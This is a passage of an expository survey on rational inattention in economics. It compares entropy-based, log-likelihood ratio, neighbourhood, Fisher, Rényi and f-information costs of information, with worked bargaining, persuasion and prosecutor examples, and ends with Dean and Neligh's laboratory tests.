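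The requirement matters because, as a deviation becomes rarer, the benefit of detecting it falls faster than the entropy cost. Suppose the price is 100 with probability ε and 40 otherwise. A buyer who always detects the high price saves 10ε on average and removes about ε(1 + ln(1/ε)) nats of uncertainty. If ε is one in a hundred, she saves 0.1 and pays 1.0. If ε is one in a million, she pays 27 times what she saves. She would therefore never pay to detect a rare mistake every time.

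To find what she would buy, let π be the probability that she accepts the equilibrium offer, and β the probability that she accepts some other price x, which occurs with probability ε. For small ε, the mutual information between the price and her decision is approximately ε D(β‖π), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Her choice of β therefore contributes about

ε [β(v − x) − k D(β‖π)]

to her payoff. Since ε multiplies both terms, it doesn't affect her choice, and the best β satisfies

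β/(1 − β) = [π/(1 − π)] e^((v − x)/k)

This is Matějka and McKay's logit formula. The refinement extends it from the prices the seller actually charges to every price, so the buyer responds gradually when the seller deviates.

The seller chooses x to maximize xβ. Raising the price by a small amount lowers β at the rate β(1 − β)/k, so his best price is x = k/(1 − β). At the equilibrium price, β has to equal π, and the logit formula allows this only if x = v or π is 0 or 1. If π were 1, she would accept every price, so he would ask for more than the good is worth and she would be wrong to accept. If they ever trade, then, the price is v, and substituting it into the seller's condition gives

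π = 1 − k/v

In the example, the seller asks for 90 and the buyer accepts 80% of the time, so he earns 72 on average. If he asked for 72, she would accept 92% of the time and he would earn 66. If he asked for 108, she would accept 60% of the time and he would earn 64. When k is at least v, the two never trade, because his best price would always exceed v. (An equilibrium without trade exists at lower values of k too, since a buyer who expects an outrageous price refuses everything.)

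The seller's expected payoff is v − k and the buyer's is zero, so inattention reduces the gains from trade by k. In *Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid 2018), the seller makes a new offer after each refusal, but when v is known, the loss from delay is still k, however quickly the offers follow one another.

The buyer does better if quality varies and only the seller observes it. Suppose the good is worth 45 or 135 with equal probability, and k is still 18. The seller asks for 53 when quality is low and 124 when it is high, and the buyer accepts 66% and 85% of the time. She overpays for bad goods and underpays for good ones, and her average payoff is 1.5 after subtracting her information cost. If someone told her the quality, the seller would charge what the good was worth and her payoff would fall to zero.

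### What the refinement leaves in place

*Competing to Commit* (Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth, 2023) extends the refinement to two sellers of the same good. With v = 90 and k = 60, a single seller asks for 90, sells a third of the time and earns 30. With two sellers, each still asks for 90 and sells a third of the time, so together they earn 60. A single seller is so tempted to overcharge an inattentive buyer that the buyer has to refuse most of his offers. A rival weakens the temptation, because a seller who raises his price also loses customers to the other seller. At k = 18, competition lowers profits, as it usually does. Both sellers ask for 36, the buyer always buys, and their combined profit is half of what a single seller would earn.

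So the refinement gives definite and sometimes surprising predictions, but it doesn't fully remove free information. When v is known, Ravid's buyer has no information cost in equilibrium because she is certain of the offer, yet she would respond differently to offers of 72 and 108. Ravid defends this as the limit of situations in which the buyer is very slightly uncertain.

Fabbri (2025), in *Attention Holdup*, finds that the same feature causes trouble when the price is fixed and the seller chooses quality. An equilibrium in which quality is certain, so attention costs nothing, passes Ravid's test. Fabbri excludes it with a second refinement, under which a buyer who pays attention always incurs a positive cost. In the only remaining equilibrium with trade, the seller randomizes between zero quality and a quality worth more than the price. As the cost of attention falls, the higher quality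 rises. Supplying zero quality then becomes more tempting, and the buyer has to buy less often to deter it. Trade disappears as the cost approaches zero.

### A cost that doesn't depend on the conjecture

Denti and colleagues trace these difficulties to the prior-dependence of the entropy cost, which they had shown no price list for experiments can reproduce. In their version of Ravid's game, a signal's cost depends only on the signal, and a signal is free only if it reveals nothing. The seller chooses from a finite list of prices that includes v, at least one lower price and at least one higher one. Denti and colleagues assume nothing else about the cost, and they prove three results for every equilibrium, with no refinement:

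- The two sometimes fail to trade.
- If they ever trade, the buyer's expected gain, before she pays for information, is positive.
- If they ever trade, the seller sometimes asks for less than v and sometimes for more.

The proof starts with the case where the buyer doesn't read the offer. Her chance of accepting is then the same at every price. If that chance is above zero, the seller asks for the highest price on the list, which is more than v, so the buyer would do better to refuse. She must therefore incur the information cost of reading the offer in any equilibrium with trade.

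If the two always traded, the buyer could accept every offer unread and save the cost of reading, so she wouldn't read, which is a contradiction. If they sometimes traded but her expected gain before information costs were zero, she could get the same by refusing every offer unread, so again she wouldn't read. Her gain can't be negative, because she can always refuse, so it must be positive, and the seller must sometimes ask for less than v. If he never asked for more than v, accepting every offer unread would be at least as good as choosing between offers, so once more she wouldn't read.

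Each step of the proof relies on the buyer saving money by not reading. If entropy is measured from her conjecture, she saves nothing when she is certain of the price, so the proof fails.

In an example of the seller's mixing, the possible prices are 60, 90 and 180, with v = 90 and k = 18 as before, and entropy is measured from a uniform reference prior over the three prices. In one equilibrium, the buyer accepts these prices 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. The seller earns 45 on average from each price, so he is willing to mix, and he asks for 60 in 22% of cases, 90 in 71% and 180 in 7%. His mixing makes reading worthwhile for the buyer, who gains 3.3 on average from trade, before an information cost of 1.6.

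Both approaches predict that inattention prevents some worthwhile trades, but they differ on how the seller behaves when v is known. Ravid's seller always asks for v, while Denti and colleagues' seller has to be unpredictable, because a buyer who already knew a contract's terms would not make the effort to read it. The second account seems more natural for contracts that take effort to read.

It is less precise about prices, though. In the example, the seller can earn anything from just above zero to almost 60 in equilibrium, whereas Ravid's refinement leaves a single equilibrium with trade. Oddly, adding a fourth price of 10, which the seller would never charge, cuts the information cost of responding to the other three by a quarter, because the uniform reference prior then gives them less weight. The three general results don't depend on such choices.

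### Paying to reduce noise

Achim and Ozbek (2025), in *Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction*, propose another cost that doesn't vanish when the learner is already certain. Their signal equals the true value plus a random error, and the learner chooses the error's distribution. The signal's cost is the average of c(x), where x is the size of the error. Because c(x) falls as x grows, more precise signals cost more. If the error's distribution doesn't depend on the true value, a given precision costs the same whether a buyer is certain what she will find or has no idea.

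The model is also easy to solve. Achim and Ozbek prove that the buyer can always do at least as well with uniformly distributed errors as with any others. So when the errors don't vary with the true value, she only has to choose the width of the distribution. They apply the model to a trade in which a buyer learns about a product's quality, and find a unique equilibrium outcome.

Detection is guaranteed not to be free only if the errors have the same distribution at every true value. The general model lets the distribution vary with the true value and averages the cost over the prior. A value with zero prior probability then adds nothing to the cost, so precision about offers the buyer never expects is free again.

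### Which communication games have this problem?

The threat in Ravid's game works because the seller can change his offer and cares whether the buyer notices. No player chooses a fact that nature determines, so if a person is certain of it, free signals about it are useless to her and don't influence anyone else's behaviour. Cusumano and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise when people pay attention only to exogenous variables, and Ravid observes that most research on rational inattention is of this kind. The problem doesn't arise for the prosecutor's choice of investigation either, because nothing he does changes the prior probability of guilt.

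Public commitment avoids this problem in many models where the receiver incurs an information cost to read a message. In Bloedel and Segal's model, for example, the receiver knows the signal before she starts reading, so a sender who changed his signal would also change her prior over messages. Ravid points to a similar solution in earlier work by Matějka, where a seller publicly commits to a distribution of prices.

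The problem recurs when the receiver faces an information cost to learn another player's private choice, such as an offer, the effort behind a product or the wording of a report. For example, a regulator who is certain that a firm will file the standard form could threaten, at no information cost, to notice any altered clause.

It can also arise when nature determines the state, if the receiver's belief when she buys information depends on a message from a sender who hasn't committed to telling the truth. The cheap-talk version of the prosecutor's problem ended in babbling. Now let the judge buy tests at an entropy cost measured from her current belief, and suppose she expects the prosecutor to tell the truth. When he says "guilty", she is certain of guilt, so a conclusive test is free. She runs it and convicts only if it confirms what he said. Lying about an innocent defendant gains him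 nothing, so he may as well be honest, and the judge learns the truth for free even though he always wants a conviction.

This equilibrium fails Ravid's test. If the prosecutor lied very rarely, the judge would still be almost certain of guilt when he said "guilty", and at that belief no test is worth its entropy cost. The equilibrium also fails if the laboratory charges a fixed price for each test, because a judge who is certain of guilt won't pay to confirm it. She convicts on his word, so he says "guilty" every time.

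## How does entropy compare with other measures of information?

Denti and colleagues' results for the bargaining game require only that the cost of information depend on the signal and not on anyone's beliefs. Entropy measured from a fixed reference prior meets this condition, but so do many costs unrelated to entropy. These costs differ in how much a second test adds, whether conclusive proof has a finite cost, and whether telling similar states apart costs more than telling very different ones apart.

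### Repeating a test

With a uniform prior, one run of the 80% test reduces entropy by 0.193 nats. A second independent run reduces it by only another 0.126 nats, just as the second patient in the drug trial added less information than the first. The table compares these reductions in entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of test results for guilty and innocent defendants.

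| Runs of the 80% test | Nats removed | Divergence between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 1.664 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 4.159 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 8.318 |
| Unlimited | 0.693 | Infinite |

Under an entropy cost, an endless series of tests costs only about 3.6 times as much as a single test. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, consider this unrealistic for someone who has to produce information, and propose a cost with constant returns. They have in mind something like a telephone survey, where the hundredth call costs as much as the first. They impose four axioms:

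- Two signals that are equally informative in Blackwell's sense cost the same.
- Two independent experiments together cost the sum of their separate costs.
- An experiment that works with probability α, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs α times as much as one that always works.
- Very similar experiments have similar costs.

Only one family of costs satisfies all four. If πi is the distribution of results in state i, then

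cost = Σi,j βij D(πi‖πj)

This is the log-likelihood ratio cost, and its formula does not include a prior. The divergence D(πi‖πj) is the average strength of the evidence against state j when the true state is i, and the coefficient βij ≥ 0 is the cost per unit of that evidence.

The third axiom is hard to reject if people can toss coins and repeat experiments. If an experiment that worked half the time cost more than half as much as the full one, a buyer could instead toss a coin and run the full one only if it landed heads. If it cost less than half, she could repeat it until it worked, which takes two attempts on average. Entropy costs also satisfy this axiom, but they violate the second.

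The log-likelihood ratio cost satisfies the second axiom because the probability of two independent results is the product of their probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. For the 80% test, the divergence is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.832 in either direction, and two runs give twice that. Constant returns are not realistic in every application. For example, a laboratory with large set-up costs would not have them.

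### Tests in sequence

Bloedel and Zhong distinguish between splitting an experiment into successive stages and splitting it into parts that run at the same time. An entropy cost measured from the buyer's current belief, as in the drug trial, stays the same when the experiment is split into stages, while the log-likelihood ratio cost stays the same when it is split into simultaneous parts.

Under the log-likelihood ratio cost, running tests in stages can cost less than running the whole procedure as a single experiment. Suppose a prosecutor runs the 80% test and repeats it only if the first result points to guilt. Let both coefficients be ½, so that each run costs 0.832. A guilty defendant needs a second run 80% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time. The formula weights the two states equally, so the whole procedure costs 1.5 × 0.832 = 1.248 as a single experiment. But if only one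 defendant in ten is guilty, the prosecutor needs the second run 26% of the time. Running the tests one at a time then costs 1.048 on average, so he would never choose the single experiment.

Bloedel and Zhong's Total Information cost corrects this by weighting each divergence by the prior probability of the true state:

cost = Σi,j μ0(i) γij D(πi‖πj)

With γ = 1, the prosecutor's procedure costs exactly 1.048. Bloedel and Zhong show that this is the only cost with constant returns that no sequence of smaller experiments can reduce. However, the cost of a signal again depends on the prior. They prove that this is unavoidable under mild conditions, because with any prior-independent cost that isn't zero everywhere, some experiment can be replaced by a sequence of experiments that costs less.

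### What certainty costs

A test that is right 99% of the time removes 0.637 nats of entropy from a uniform prior, and one that is right 99.99% of the time removes 0.692. Going from there to certainty adds almost nothing to the entropy cost. The divergences for the same two tests are 4.5 and 9.2, and every further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 2.3, so certainty has infinite cost under divergence.

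Entropy and the divergence both contain the logarithm of the error rate, which grows without limit in size as the error rate falls. In entropy, a remaining doubt of δ contributes about δ ln(1/δ), which goes to zero because δ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The divergence instead multiplies the logarithm by the probability of getting the result in the state where it is correct. That probability doesn't shrink, so the divergence grows without limit. Pomatto and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only experiments that never rule out a state.

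This matters to the prosecutor, whose best investigation proves innocence when signals are free. The log-likelihood ratio cost is posterior separable, so the graphical method still works. With equal coefficients β and a prior of 0.3, the charge for leaving the judge with belief p is

β ln[p/(1 − p)] × [p/0.3 − (1 − p)/0.7]

This is zero at 0.5, where the judge convicts. If p is her belief when she acquits, averaging over the two results gives a cost per conviction of

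(20/21) β ln[(1 − p)/p]

As p approaches zero, so that acquittal becomes proof of innocence, each conviction costs more than any amount the prosecutor could name.

To compare the log-likelihood ratio cost with entropy, we set β so that the 80% test costs the same under both, using a uniform reference prior for entropy. At k = 2, the prosecutor acts almost the same under either cost. At k = 0.1, about one acquitted defendant in 120 is guilty under the log-likelihood ratio cost, compared with one in a million under entropy. When k is small, halving it roughly halves the remaining doubt under the log-likelihood ratio cost, but under entropy the doubt shrinks exponentially.

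The contrast is starker for a sender who wants to prove innocence. Suppose a defence lawyer gains 1 if the judge releases his client, and she will do so only if she is certain he is innocent. At k = 0.5, a conclusive test costs 0.347 under entropy with a uniform reference prior. The test frees the client 70% of the time, so the lawyer's expected net gain is 0.353. Under the log-likelihood ratio cost with positive coefficients, proving innocence with certainty has infinite cost, so he runs no test, however much he values his client's freedom. The cost of the evidence he needs would be finite if the judge accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of guilt.

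The coefficients can also make the cost of one kind of proof finite and the other infinite. Pomatto and colleagues illustrate this with Karl Popper's example that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. In a criminal case, camera footage might establish an alibi at once, while nothing comparable establishes guilt. Of the two tests described earlier, X can prove innocence and Y can prove guilt. With a uniform prior, they cost the same under entropy. But if the coefficient for evidence against guilt in innocent cases is zero and the other is 1, X costs 0.693 and Y has infinite cost.

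### Telling similar states apart

*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) describes a bet on a screen of 100 red and blue balls. There are 40, 49, 51 or 60 red balls, with equal probability. A player who accepts the bet wins y if most of the balls are blue and loses y if most are red. Most people would find 40 red balls much easier to recognize as a minority than 49. With an entropy-based information cost, however, the player accepts equally often in both cases.

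This follows from Shannon's requirement that uncertainty add up when a choice is split into stages. Uncertainty about the number of red balls equals uncertainty about which colour is in the majority plus the uncertainty that remains once the majority is known. The player's winnings depend only on the majority. If she accepted more often with 40 red balls than with 49, her signal would carry information about the exact number, which would raise her information cost without increasing her winnings.

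Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, give similar states a "neighbourhood" in common, and make information expensive only if it separates states that share one. A state can belong to several neighbourhoods. If entropy measures uncertainty within each, then

cost = Σn cn Pr(n) In

where Pr(n) is the prior probability that the state lies in neighbourhood n, In is the mutual information between state and signal given that it does, and cn is a price. Ordinary mutual information is the special case in which all the states share a single neighbourhood.

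For the balls, let each adjacent pair be a neighbourhood: 40 and 49, 49 and 51, and 51 and 60. Suppose all three prices are 1. A test that reveals the majority colour separates only the middle pair, so it costs ½ × 0.693 = 0.347. A test that groups 40 with 51, and 49 with 60, separates all three pairs, so it costs three times as much. Under entropy the two tests cost the same, because each removes 0.693 nats.

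The player also behaves differently under the neighbourhood cost. With y = 1, she accepts the bet 96% of the time when there are 40 red balls, 82% when there are 49, 18% when there are 51 and 4% when there are 60. Under an entropy cost that made her equally accurate overall, she would accept 89% of the time with 40 or 49 red balls and 11% of the time with 51 or 60. Her choices vary more gradually under the neighbourhood cost because it discourages a sharp change between 49 and 51.

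The log-likelihood ratio cost can also depend on the distance between states, through its coefficients. When the states are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues set βij proportional to 1/(i − j)². They derive this from the idea that a measurement with a given normally distributed error should cost the same whatever values the economist thinks possible. The divergence between states i and j under this measurement is (i − j)²/2σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. Multiplying by βij cancels (i − j)² and leaves a cost proportional to 1/σ².

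They apply this to national income per head, which might be any whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. At any given accuracy, learning whether the number is odd or even costs more than 6,000 times as much as learning whether it exceeds 50,000. Under entropy with a uniform prior, the two questions cost practically the same. Equal costs may be reasonable for someone reading the figure in a newspaper, where the last digit is as legible as the first, but not for the statistical office that has to measure it.

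### Fisher information

When the state varies continuously, Hébert and Woodford's cost can become an average of Fisher information. For a signal with two results, let p(θ) be the probability of the first result in state θ, and let μ0(θ) be the prior density. Then

cost = ∫ μ0(θ) p′(θ)² / [p(θ)(1 − p(θ))] dθ

times a price. The cost depends on how quickly the probabilities change with the state. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* also derives it from divergences. The divergence between two states a small distance d apart is approximately half the Fisher information times d². Dividing by d², as in Pomatto and colleagues' coefficients, and letting d shrink leaves a multiple of the Fisher information.

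Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of a "pass" rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.8 over an interval of width w. The cost based on Fisher information is about 1.66/w, so halving the width doubles the cost, and an abrupt jump has infinite cost. Under entropy, the cost of an abrupt jump at θ = 0.5 is 0.193 times the unit cost of information.

This matters for persuasion because many of the best signals in earlier models reveal whether a product's quality is above or below some threshold. A sender facing a Fisher-information cost would never choose such a signal. The chance of a pass would have to rise gradually with quality, so some products just below the threshold would pass and others just above it would fail. In the binary choice problem that *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* solves, where the advantage of one action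 rises with the state and the prior is uniform, any informative optimal response is S-shaped, and higher stakes make it steeper near the threshold.

The choice of information cost can also determine how many equilibria a game has. In a currency crisis, each speculator gains by attacking only if enough others do. Hébert and Woodford explain that with an entropy-based cost, speculators can all switch abruptly at the same level of reserves, and many such levels can support an equilibrium. With a Fisher-information cost, their responses change smoothly with reserves and the equilibrium is unique.

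Some facts are harder to learn than others for reasons besides distance. Walker-Jones describes an investor choosing between a local business and a foreign one, each equally likely to be good or bad. Under entropy, learning about either costs the same. His alternative, Multisource Shannon Entropy, can assign a lower cost to learning about the local business. The investor then studies it more closely, so she is more likely to choose it if both businesses are good and less likely to if both are bad.

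### Rényi costs

All the cost functions so far assign a cost to each posterior and take the average. Under them, if a laboratory tosses a coin to decide which of two tests to run, and reports which one it chose, the combined experiment costs exactly the average of the two. *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (Bordoli and Iijima, 2025) allows it to cost less, on the principle that balanced information should cost less than extreme information. For the same reason, it allows two different tests to cost less together than separately. Two runs of the same test still cost exactly twice as much as one, because repeating a test doesn't make the information more balanced.

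Their simplest new cost uses Rényi divergence, a generalization of Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the symmetric version for two states,

cost = −2λ ln Σs √[πG(s) πI(s)]

where πG and πI are the distributions of results for guilty and innocent defendants. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when no result is possible in both states.

For the 80% test the overlap is 0.8, so the cost at λ = 1 is 0.446. Two runs have an overlap of 0.64 and cost 0.893, exactly double. Test X has an overlap of 0.707 and costs 0.693, even though it sometimes proves innocence. Only a test that always reveals the truth has an infinite cost. Bordoli and Iijima count this as an advantage over costs based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, because economists often want to model evidence that is occasionally conclusive. The benefit of the prosecutor's original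 investigation would therefore exceed its cost if λ were small enough, although, as with entropy, removing the last bit of doubt would never be worthwhile.

The Rényi cost has a weakness when buyers can repeat experiments. Suppose the 80% test works only half the time. Its overlap is 0.9 and its cost is 0.211, which is less than half the reliable test's cost of 0.446. A buyer could repeat the unreliable version until it worked and pay 0.421 on average, so she would never buy the reliable one.

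A second special case avoids this by taking the largest of several log-likelihood ratio costs. Suppose the cost is the larger of D(πG‖πI) and D(πI‖πG). One test flags 99% of the guilty and half the innocent, and another flags half the guilty and 1% of the innocent. Each costs 1.61 alone, because it provides much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. Together they cost 2.25, while two runs of either cost 3.23.

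Giving up the averaging rule changes how many actions a decision maker may need. If a cost is posterior separable and there are two states, she never needs more than two results, so she can ignore all but two of her actions. Laboratory subjects often use a third action, and Bordoli and Iijima show that the Rényi cost can make this strictly optimal over a range of payoffs.

A sender with a Rényi cost can't simply subtract a term at each posterior, but the graph is still useful. The Rényi cost is an increasing convex function of a posterior-separable cost. Mixing two signals averages both the sender's payoff and the separable cost, so his best signal is also a best signal under the separable cost multiplied by some constant. The economist has to find that constant, which is the rate at which the Rényi cost rises with the separable cost at the optimum.

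### f-information

Bloedel and colleagues generalize mutual information in a different way. They compare the distributions of results in the various states with a common reference distribution q, and choose q to make the total discrepancy as small as possible:

cost = minq Σs q(s) f(π1(s)/q(s), …, πn(s)/q(s))

Here f is a nonnegative convex function that equals zero when all the ratios are 1. They call this cost f-information and compare it to variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from the value that minimizes that average. With the right logarithmic f, the q that minimizes the cost is the overall distribution of results, and the cost is mutual information. Other choices of f give every posterior-separable cost and many that are not.

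As a simple example, let f be the average of (t − 1)² over the states, where t is the ratio for each state and both states have weight ½. The 80% test then costs 0.36, two runs cost 0.505 and a conclusive test costs 1. As under entropy, two runs cost less than twice as much as one, and a conclusive test has a finite cost. For test X, the best q assigns a flag a probability of 0.69, although the test flags 75% of defendants.

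This cost also changes how someone responds to incentives. Suppose a judge with a 50:50 belief gains u from a correct verdict, and her information cost is κ times the one above. Her best test is right with probability ½ + u/(8κ), so her accuracy rises linearly with the stakes and reaches certainty at u = 4κ, whereas under entropy she never reaches certainty. Bloedel and colleagues derive a general version of Matějka and McKay's formula, in which a function determined by f replaces the exponential.

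Their framework can also account for how similar states are. Their Nested Shannon entropy groups similar states and treats learning as two steps, first finding the right group and then the state within it. They know of no simple connection between f-information and the Rényi costs.

### The costs side by side

In the table, "optional" means that the economist can choose coefficients that make similar states costlier to tell apart. The entries for neighbourhood-based costs apply when the cost uses entropy within each neighbourhood and there are finitely many states.

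| Cost | Does a signal's price depend on the prior? | Two runs of one test | A fully conclusive test | Similar states cost more to separate | Posterior separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, actual prior | Yes | Less than double | Finite | No | Yes |
| Entropy, reference prior | No | Less than double | Finite | No | Yes |
| Log-likelihood ratio | No | Double | Infinite | Optional | Yes |
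| Total Information | Yes | Double | Infinite | Optional | Yes |
| Neighbourhood-based | Yes | Less than double | Finite | Yes | Yes |
| Fisher information | Yes | Double | Infinite | Yes | Yes |
| Rényi | No | Double | Infinite, though occasional proof is finite | Partly, through weights on states | No |
| Largest of several log-likelihood ratio costs | No | Double | Infinite | Optional | No |
| f-information | Depends on f | Depends on f | Depends on f | Depends on f | Only for some f |

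## What justifies the entropy cost, and does behaviour fit it?

Economists borrowed entropy from communication engineering, where Shannon's theorems about noisy channels justify it. If those theorems also justify it in persuasion, they should do so when the sender has to use a noisy channel. Other economists derive entropy-like costs from the assumption that people learn in small steps, or from conditions on choices that experiments can test.

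### Persuasion through a limited channel

In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2019) study a sender who commits to a signal about many identical problems at once, but can reach the receiver only through a channel of limited capacity. They don't assume any cost of information.

In their main example, a firm wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With unlimited messages, the firm would get 57% of its projects approved. If it can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects, describing half the projects and ignoring the rest gets 29% approved. The firm does better by pairing projects and saying "yes" whenever both are good, one time in six when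 exactly one is good, and never when both are bad. After a "yes", investors are 7/8 sure of each project and approve both, so a third of all projects are approved. Larger groups do better, and the best approval rate approaches 52% as the number of projects grows.

Entropy determines this limit. A yes-or-no message carries at most one bit, so the firm has half a bit per project. However it designs its messages, they can't remove more uncertainty than the channel can carry. If c is the capacity per project, the average signal about a project must satisfy

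H(μ0) − Σs τ(μs) H(μs) ≤ c

with entropy in bits. The left side is mutual information. Le Treust and Tomala prove that the sender's best payoff under this constraint is an upper bound for any number of problems, and that he can get as close to it as he likes if there are enough of them. They use Shannon's coding methods, but need an extra step. An engineer can assume that the recipient takes a decoded message at face value, whereas investors apply Bayes' rule to everything they receive. The proof shows that their posteriors still end up close to the sender's targets for almost all projects.

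An economist can replace the constraint with a price per bit equal to the multiplier on the constraint, which is Sims's shadow price of capacity. In the example, the best signal leaves investors with a belief of 0.095 or 0.875 that a project is good. The shadow price t solves t D(0.875‖0.095) = 1, the same kind of condition as in the prosecutor's problem, and comes to 0.41 per bit. A firm that had unlimited messages but paid 0.41 for each bit would choose the same signal, so the entropy cost here follows from the channel and does not have to be assumed.

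Le Treust and Tomala point out two differences from an ordinary information cost. The cost applies only to information beyond the channel's capacity, and the price per bit depends on the problem. In the example, the price is 1.12 if the capacity is 0.19 bits per project, 0.41 if the capacity is 0.5, and zero if the capacity exceeds 0.69. If an approval became twice as valuable to the firm, this shadow price would double and the signal wouldn't change, whereas with a fixed price the firm would reveal more. The channel therefore justifies the entropy formula, but not holding k fixed while the stakes change.

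Under a capacity limit, the sender may also need more posteriors than there are states. Suppose each project comes in two versions, exactly one of which is good, and investors will approve either version if they are 7/8 sure it is good. With a capacity of 0.19 bits, the best signal with two posteriors wins approval for 30% of projects. The firm can raise this to 41% with three posteriors, by leaving investors at 50:50 about most projects and making them 7/8 sure of one version or the other for the rest. If the firm instead paid a fixed price per bit, it would never need more than two posteriors when there are two states.

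### Why one problem is not enough

Suppose the channel reverses each message a quarter of the time, which gives it a capacity of 0.19 bits per use. If the firm has one project and can send one message, investors can never be more than 75% sure that the project is good, so they never approve it. Under the entropy constraint, the firm would get approval 30% of the time. It can approach that rate only if it has many projects and spreads the information about each one over a long series of messages, so that investors can correct most of the errors. With a single project, the entropy constraint gives only an upper bound, which may be far above what the firm can achieve.

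This justification therefore suits an auditor with hundreds of similar files better than a judge with one trial. Le Treust and Tomala extend the result to several types of problem, as long as there are many of each. All the types share one channel, so one shadow price applies to all of them. This partly answers Sims's doubts about pricing unrelated information at the same rate, but only where the different kinds of information compete for the same capacity.

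### Learning in small steps

A different justification starts from how people acquire information. Bloedel and Zhong distinguish the cost of each step from the indirect cost of a signal, which is the lowest expected total cost of producing it through any sequence of steps.

The indirect cost can depend on the prior even if the price of each step doesn't. Adapting an example from Denti and colleagues, suppose a laboratory offers two tests. Test Y is free and flags half the guilty and none of the innocent, while a conclusive test costs 1. A prosecutor who wants the truth runs Y first and buys the conclusive test only if Y flags nothing. He pays half the time if the defendant is guilty and every time if the defendant is innocent. His expected cost is 0.95 when the prior probability of guilt is 0.1, and 0.55 when it is 0.9. Bloedel and Zhong's theorem implies that such dependence is unavoidable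 when people learn sequentially and optimally. In their view, economists who object to this dependence implicitly assume that people must learn everything at once.

Which costs can result from this kind of optimization? If we consider only costs that are smooth enough, Bloedel and Zhong's answer is the uniformly posterior-separable ones. A calculation with two states shows how small steps produce entropy. Suppose an observation moves the belief μ up or down by a small amount d with equal probability. Entropy then falls on average by about

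d² / [2μ(1 − μ)]

If each observation costs k times this amount, a series of observations costs k times the total expected fall in entropy, whatever path the learner's beliefs take. But another positive function of μ could replace 1/[μ(1 − μ)] and would give a different measure of uncertainty. The argument from small steps therefore supports the whole family of uniformly posterior-separable costs, and supports entropy only if the cost of a step varies with beliefs as 1/[μ(1 − μ)]. Hébert and Woodford also derive their neighbourhood-based costs from a sequential sampling problem.

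The argument also requires that a long series of tiny observations never cost more than one large experiment. Bloedel and Zhong show that the indirect cost is uniformly posterior separable only if this condition holds. A clinic that charged a fee for every visit would violate it.

### The reply from Denti and colleagues

Denti and colleagues consider the argument circular if the cost of a step can vary freely with beliefs. To explain why the total cost depends on the prior, economists would then have to explain why the cost of each step depends on the current belief.

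Suppose a researcher watches a very noisy gauge that drifts up if a drug is good and down if it is bad. In one second, her belief μ typically moves by an amount proportional to μ(1 − μ). Substituting this for d above shows that the total is an entropy cost only if the cost per second is also proportional to μ(1 − μ). Watching the gauge for a second would then cost about 25 times as much at a belief of 0.5 as at 0.01.

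If every second has the same cost, the resulting cost function is different. According to Denti and colleagues, Morris and Strack showed that, up to a constant, it is the Total Information cost with equal coefficients. Bloedel and Zhong show that this is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that can come from steps whose costs don't depend on beliefs, and that it can do so only when there are exactly two states.

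So the sequential argument doesn't justify using entropy to describe laboratory prices. It is a better argument for using entropy to describe mental effort, where expectations can make each step easier, as they did for the clerk who checked her files in batches.

### Ignoring distinctions that don't matter

Caplin, Dean and Leahy show that, among uniformly posterior-separable costs, only the entropy cost (mutual information) always leads to behaviour that is what they call invariant under compression. If each available action has the same payoff in two states, a person who behaves this way chooses each action with the same probability in both. An economist can then merge the two states without changing any prediction. Matějka and McKay's logit formula shows why mutual information leads to this behaviour, since the state affects the probability of each action only through the payoffs.

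Bloedel and Zhong arrive at mutual information with a similar argument. If people can ignore any aspect of the state for free, then under regularity conditions mutual information is the only indirect cost that stays the same when an economist merges or splits states. They conclude that mutual information is the ideal cost for processing information and Total Information is the ideal cost for producing it.

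Compression invariance therefore rules out a common pattern of mistakes. This property makes the entropy cost predict as many errors with 49 red balls as with 40 in Walker-Jones's bet on red and blue balls.

### Do people learn enough when the stakes rise?

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these predictions on students at New York University and Columbia. Each question showed a subject 100 red and blue balls on a screen and asked her to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. With no time limit, subjects could count the balls, and a few did, so most mistakes came from unwillingness to make the effort. Each subject faced every decision problem 50 or 75 times, so Dean and Neligh could estimate how often she chose each action in each state.

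Dean and Neligh first tested whether attention responds to the available options. Their 28 subjects saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A safe option paid 50 points, and each point raised the chance of winning a $20 prize. In one version, a second option paid 40 points for 49 red balls and 55 for 51, so subjects had little reason to look closely. Adding a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51, made looking worthwhile, and subjects who looked also learned when the second option was best. Across all versions, the share choosing the second option when there were 51 red balls rose from 28% to 56% once the third was added. If attention were fixed, adding an option could never make another one more popular.

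Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. The 52 subjects again had to distinguish 49 red balls from 51, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. With an entropy cost of λ per nat and a reward of u, the accuracy should be

e^(u/λ) / (1 + e^(u/λ))

The accuracy at one reward therefore determines λ, which determines the accuracy at every other reward. The table applies this formula to the subjects' average choices.

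| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Price λ that fits this row | Accuracy predicted from the 40-point row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 53% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 71% |
| 70 | 73% | 72 | 83% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | 89% |

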